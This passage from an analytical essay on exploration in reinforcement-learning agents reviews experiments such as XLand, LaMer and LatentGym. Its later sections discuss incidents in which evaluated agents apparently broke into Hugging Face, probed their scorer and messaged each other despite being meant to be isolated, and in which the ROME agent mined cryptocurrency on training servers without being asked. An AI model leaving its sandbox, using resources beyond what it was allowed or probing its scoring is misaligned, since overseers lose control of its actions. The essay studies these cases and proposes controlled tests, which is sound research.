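Keys and partners are simple means, but the best-known case of tool use in simulated agents bears on whether more complex skills carry over. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents in opposing teams. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and seekers learned to get in with ramps. Unlike the XLand agents, these agents learned to use tools in a single game, where every improvement by one team pressured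 the other to adapt.

To find out whether the agents could use their skills elsewhere, Baker and colleagues wrote five tests of abilities such as navigation, construction and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). They trained the agents further on each test and compared them with agents that started from scratch and with agents whose earlier training had rewarded exploration for its own sake, known as intrinsic motivation.

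On several of the tests, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or ended with better scores than the other two groups, but the differences were not drastic. Baker and colleagues conclude that much of what the agents had learned was entangled and hard to fine-tune, which may mean that the network did not store how to use a ramp separately from how to catch hiders.

These tests measure how quickly an agent learns with further training, not whether it uses a ramp the first time it sees a new task. They can't show harmful persistence, because further training would remove a habit that lowers reward. The third group is the most useful here because its designers deliberately gave it a drive to explore. The differences were modest, so tool skills from hide and seek did not prepare agents for new tasks much better than that drive did.

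Earlier training helped much more in XLand, where agents given further training reached 77%, against 9% for agents that started from scratch. The XLand agent had practised on vast numbers of tasks, but its new tasks also used the same controls and goal language as the old ones. The comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

### Training conditions and outcomes

The table sets each outcome beside what the agent had met in training.

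| Behaviour | What changed | Outcome | Relevant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the current goal (XLand) | New goal in mid-game | Transferred | Many different goals, and a memory that never receives the goal |
| Stepping off edges (XLand) | A drop with no way back | Persisted, with some harm | Only drops with a way back |
| Experimenting (XLand) | The unknown was a player, not an arrangement of cubes | Failed | Few games that rewarded testing a player |
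| Collecting keys | More keys than chests | Persisted harmfully | Every reachable key was useful |
| Following a partner | The partner was wrong | Persisted harmfully | Only near-perfect partners |
| Building with boxes and ramps | Other tasks, with further training | Transferred in part | One game against improving opponents |

The behaviours that persisted even when harmful had almost always been useful in training, as the diversity view predicts. The failure with the follower looks different, because the agent lacked opportunities to learn the behaviour.

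The table shows that tactics sometimes turn into drives in small games, but not how often. Langosco and colleagues built their games to produce failures, and researchers have less reason to publish a case in which an agent stopped collecting keys once they were no longer useful.

How much variation an agent needs in training seems to depend on the kind of variation. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for the coin much more often. In a maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese reward anywhere within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. An agent may learn more from a few games in which its habit is plainly wrong than from many in which it is slightly wrong.

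Researchers also need to distinguish an agent that persists from one that has broken down. Langosco and colleagues do this on a small grid by using the agent's path to estimate whether it is heading for some square or following a fixed rule that links the kind of cell in front of it to its next move. Their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it walked to the goal's former location, and 0.07 when it got lost after starting from an unfamiliar square. They warn that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so it could not be applied to XLand as it stands.

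*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) would be a convenient place to run the missing test of whether an agent keeps experimenting when it has nothing left to learn, though nobody appears to have used it for this. This small grid version of XLand is open-source and runs at millions of steps per second. At one million steps per second, simulating the 16 billion steps of an early XLand training run would take under five hours, not counting the time to train the network.

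A researcher could add readable rules to 2% of the training tasks for one group of agents and to 20% for another, then give both groups new tasks in which every rule is readable. If the 2% group goes straight to the right pair of objects, needless testing is as easy to prevent as the mistake in CoinRun. If only the 20% group does, the mix of training tasks determines whether testing becomes a habit. The evidence for a standing drive would be strongest if both groups kept testing but used the rule text correctly when a wrong pair would end the game.

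## Exploration in language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

The XLand agents started from random weights, so any exploration came from their rewards, their tasks and the design of their networks. Most agents built in 2025 and 2026 start from a language model, a network already trained to predict human text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to act, for example by typing commands, using websites or playing text-based games. Such an agent may explore because it learned to through reinforcement learning, because people explore in its training text, or because it was instructed to.

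### Paying for success in later attempts

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model in much the same way as AdA was trained. Their method, LaMer, lets the model try a task up to three times from the same starting state and stops at the first success. After a failure, the model writes a review of what went wrong and a new plan, then reads these notes and the record of its earlier attempts before trying again.

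A success earns 10 points and ends the episode, while a failure earns nothing. Training also credits each action with later success, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt, so a success on the second attempt counts for 6 points and one on the third for 3.6. For example, one agent might have a 40% chance of winning any attempt, regardless of earlier ones. Another might use its first attempt to explore, winning it only 25% of the time, but have a 90% chance of winning each later attempt. With a single attempt, the first agent averages 4 points and the second 2.5. With up to three attempts, they average 5.96 and 6.79. In the three-attempt case, exploring gives the higher average if the discount factor is above about 0.37.

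Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which every attempt is independent and only its own result counts. Both versions started from Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, and used the same number of attempts per weight update. The table gives the share of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts by LaMer and by the strongest of four ordinary methods. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can see the whole board. In MineSweeper, three mines are hidden on a 36-cell board. In Webshop, the agent must find a product that matches a description in a simulated online shop.

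| Task and training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper, ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

LaMer does worse than ordinary training on the first attempt in MineSweeper and Webshop, which hide information from the agent, but not in Sokoban, where the agent can see everything. An agent that gives up early reward for information should produce this pattern, and AdA never did. The evidence is thin, though, because when Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer was ahead even on the first attempt, by 47.7% to 39.1% in MineSweeper.

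If the loss is real, the agent also suffers it when it gets only one attempt. Unlike AdA's inputs, the prompts Jiang and colleagues print don't mention how many attempts remain, so the agent can't tell whether its first attempt is its only one. With one attempt, the MineSweeper agent solves 44.1% of boards, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary agent. This is exploration whether or not it is useful, but the agent lacks the information it would need to stop. Varying the number of attempts in training and stating it in the prompt would show whether the first-attempt score recovers.

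The title's claim that this training "induces" exploration needs some qualification. Jiang and colleagues measured how much the agent's sequences of actions varied when it tried the same task many times. The untrained model varied most, ordinary training reduced the variety sharply, and LaMer preserved more of it, so the variety came from the language model. Variety is also a poor measure of exploration, since the untrained model solved only 8.6% of the MineSweeper boards within three attempts despite varying most.

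Part of the gain comes from the notes. When the team let the ordinary agent read its earlier attempts and reviews, its three-attempt score in MineSweeper rose from 55.1% to 60.4%, closing about a quarter of the gap to LaMer. LaMer agents that could read only their reviews scored 80.5%, against 74.4% for those that could also read the full record. In Sokoban, agents that had the record but no reviews solved 34.8%, fewer than the ordinary agent. The agent writes reviews because the prompt tells it to identify its mistakes and devise an improved plan. The reviews can be useful even when their reasoning is unsound. In a MineSweeper example that Jiang and colleagues print, the agent recommends opening a cell because it is not next to any opened cell, then names an opened cell next to it.

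To test agents on unfamiliar tasks, the team used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. On cooling an object and putting it somewhere, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, against 58.1% for ordinary training and 42.8% for the untrained model. On putting away two objects, the rates were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%. These large gains are good evidence that the training carries over to similar tasks, since the training chores included heating an object and putting it somewhere. They don't show how the agent would behave in a chore with nothing to find out.

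### Handing one agent's history to another

A rising score can't show whether an agent has become better at finding things out or at using what it has found. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) built a set of text games to separate the two. The agent plays ten games in a row, and a hidden rule connects them. In number guessing, for example, it has to find a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. It isn't told that the answer always comes from the same three numbers.

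One test separates exploration from the use of information by swapping agents partway through a sequence of games. The first agent plays the first K games, and a second agent receives the full record and plays the rest. Changing only the first agent measures exploration, because only the record differs, and changing only the second measures the use of information.

Mittal and colleagues applied this to two copies of Qwen3-8B, one trained on single games and the other on sequences of ten games, with reward depending on all ten. In number guessing, a record left by the sequence-trained agent raised later reward by 0.7% to 17.4%, depending on when the swap happened and which agent took over. Putting the sequence-trained agent in charge of the later games raised it by 13.0% to 30.1%, so most of the benefit came from using information better. The gain from the record may overstate how much better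 the agent explores. A game that ends in failure doesn't reveal its number, so an agent that wins more games leaves a more useful record even if it doesn't explore more. The balance between the two gains differs in the other games.

Both agents scored lower than they would have by halving the range with each guess. A correct answer on guess t earns 1 − 0.02t, and halving takes about nine guesses on average, so it earns 0.82 a game, or 8.2 over ten games, with no learning from one game to the next. The sequence-trained agent averaged 5.78 and the single-game agent 3.36. The sequence-trained agent did learn across games, since its reward rose by 75% from the first game to the last, but it was making up for poor play that halving the range would have avoided.

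The results on one held-out rule count against a general drive to explore. In the Secretary game, the agent sees 20 scores one at a time and must accept one without going back. The highest score earns 1 point and any other earns at most half a point. In the training sequences, the highest score came first, or second, or was the only one above 0.6. Under the held-out rule, the scores rise steadily, so an agent that rejects everything gets the last and highest score and earns the full point. The sequence-trained agent earned 4.31 over ten games, compared with 4.43 for the single-game agent and 4.33 for the untrained model. Rejecting every candidate in one game would have revealed the pattern and still earned the full point. An agent that accepts early never sees the later scores, much like the beginners in Norman and Clune's experiments who stop testing before they can benefit from it.

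Mittal and colleagues also trained an agent on three games and tested it on a fourth. The agent beat the untrained model in all four cases, by 14% on average, but the comparison did not include an agent trained on a single game. On number guessing, its reward fell by 9% between the first game and the last, so its advantage there can't have come from learning the hidden rule.

Larger models with no such training often didn't look for the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept halving the range in later number-guessing games even after an answer had repeated. Their developers have since replaced all three with stronger models. With only three possible answers, a repeat is certain by the fourth game. If the numbers were unrelated, the chance of a repeat in four games would be about 0.6%. An agent that initially gave a shared rule only a 1% chance should therefore raise that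 to about 63% after seeing a repeat within four games, and trying an old answer uses at most one extra guess.

In some games, a full description of the rule made these models do worse. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the description gave the models a competing subgoal of demonstrating the pattern. In one word game, for instance, models proposed words that the rules don't allow. This is closer to over-obedience than to curiosity, but it resembles a drive in that the agent neglects the task to pursue something that was meant as a means to it.

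### Games without instructions

In XLand the agent can always read its goal. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives no instructions, so the agent has to work out both how each game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, first published in March 2026 and revised in April, the best AI model at the release scored 0.50%. In July, the foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5*. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the games and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text available to it during play.

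A high score is good evidence that an agent can find out what it needs in an unfamiliar game, which no model could do to any useful extent six months earlier. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better exploration. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from better context handling, with the same weights in both tests. An agent that loses track of its earlier findings has to rediscover them or play without them, so the score depends on memory as well as exploration, as AdA's scores did.

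The benchmark also can't distinguish a drive to explore from a tactic, because every game requires the agent to find something out. To tell them apart, the foundation would need a second version of each game with the rules and goal written out. The difference between an agent's scores on the two versions would show how much worse it does when it has to discover them. Actions that only test what the text already states would be equivalent to carrying the sphere to the pyramid when the rules are visible.

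### Agents that looked into their own scoring

OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' actions and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It judged that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

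If METR is right, the agents were gathering information where nobody had asked them to. An agent might do this because the information can increase its reward. Suppose a scorer accepts only one of four ways of presenting a solution, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent with a correct solution then succeeds a quarter of the time by guessing and every time if it finds out, so finding out adds three quarters of the available reward. It would add nothing if the prompt had stated the scoring rule. Knowing how the scorer works also helps with almost any scored task, so one would expect an agent trained on many such tasks to look for this information often. Frequent searching is therefore as compatible with a conditional tactic as with a drive.

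Axios' *Scoop* (2026) supports the view that exploration is a conditional tactic. A source told Axios that the agent had reached systems linked to the project behind the benchmark it was working on, which suggests that it was still pursuing its assigned objective after it left the test environment. But the source was anonymous, and an agent curious about scorers in general would have gone to the same systems. Rerunning the evaluation in a sealed environment, and explaining the scoring rule to half of the agents, would show whether they leave the scorer alone once they know the rule.

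METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If each agent had decided alone, that proportion would be a precise estimate of the agents' tendency to join. But agents that read each other's messages can copy each other, as the partner-following agent copied its partner, so their decisions can't be treated as independent measurements. At one extreme, a single agent could have had the idea and the others followed it.

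The cause is even harder to identify because the evaluation tested the ability to break into systems, so the instructions called for hacking, though not against the target the agents chose. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* notes that OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards for this work, and that some experts blame a badly built test environment. It still rejects descriptions of the event as anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue. A faulty environment explains how the agents could get out, but not why they went where they did.

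### Cryptocurrency mining on the training servers

The other widely discussed case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), in which a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba describes building a language-model agent called ROME. The company's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. When the violations recurred across several runs, they matched the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had diverted graphics processors to mining and opened a connection to an outside address on its own initiative. No prompt had asked for this and the tasks didn't require it. The developers call it an "instrumental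 side effect" of tool use under reinforcement learning.

That phrase started a dispute because "instrumental" implies that mining served some end, and the developers don't name one. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to the convergent instrumental goals that safety researchers expect of powerful AI. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* goes further, presenting mining as a way for the agent to get a high score. Nothing the developers published supports that claim, since they give no reward figures for the episodes with mining. Live Science adds that the trigger is unclear and that ROME's training data may have covered mining.

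In other explanations, the agent had no use for money. In *sfv's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, sfv wondered whether the agent had tried to copy itself out of Alibaba's systems. Another user replied that it may instead have installed a malicious software package, since the outside connection would be very useful to an intruder but almost useless to an agent already working inside those systems. The developers' logs don't rule this out, because the agent would also have started the installation itself. According to a follow-up on X that readers attributed to Alibaba, the model was investigating unusual processor use on a server and simulated a miner to have a suspicious process to examine, all inside an isolated sandbox. If so, the mining was a clumsy means to the assigned task. But that account is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes violations across several runs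 and outside the sandbox.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Mining helped with the task | Higher reward in episodes with mining, and some use of the proceeds |
| Reward strengthened a habit | Mining becomes more common as training goes on |
| The agent copied something from human text | The model mines about as often before reinforcement learning |
| A malicious package did it | The mining code arrives with installed software |
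| The agent simulated a miner for a security audit | Mining only in tasks about suspicious processes |

The developers have records that could show which of these explanations is right, but they haven't published them. It's also unclear which model was responsible. Their account refers to reinforcement learning throughout, but it appears in a section about preparing training data, a stage at which they ran several language models to collect examples.

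How often the behavior occurred also matters, because a language model chooses its actions partly at random and will occasionally do things it has hardly any tendency to do. Live Science reports that ROME trained on more than a million recorded attempts. If, hypothetically, a sequence of actions had a one in 100,000 chance of occurring per attempt, it would occur about ten times in a million attempts. That would set off a firewall repeatedly even if the model had no drive to acquire resources.

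### Separating text, prompt and reward

Both incidents are strong evidence that such unrequested behaviour occurs outside the setting the designers intended. The evidence is stronger for the Hugging Face incident, which the developer and an outside investigator both describe, than for the mining incident, for which one team has given accounts that may conflict. Neither incident is much evidence about the cause, because the agents differed from the XLand agents in three ways at once. They had learned from human text, they followed written instructions, and they were rewarded for different tasks. A model that has read about intrusions and mining could produce either behaviour even if reinforcement learning taught it nothing new.

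The controlled studies are more informative about cause because they change one thing at a time. Mittal and colleagues compare the same model before training, after training on single games and after training on sequences, under the same prompts, so any difference between the two trained versions must come from the training. One could study the mining the same way. The ROME team has already built a system that plants opportunities for unsafe actions in ordinary tasks, such as a shortcut that involves changing protected system files. The team could run the model from before reinforcement learning and the finished model on the same planted tasks, in a sealed environment, and count how often each takes an opportunity that doesn't help with the task. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, the team would need about 3,000 runs with no cases.
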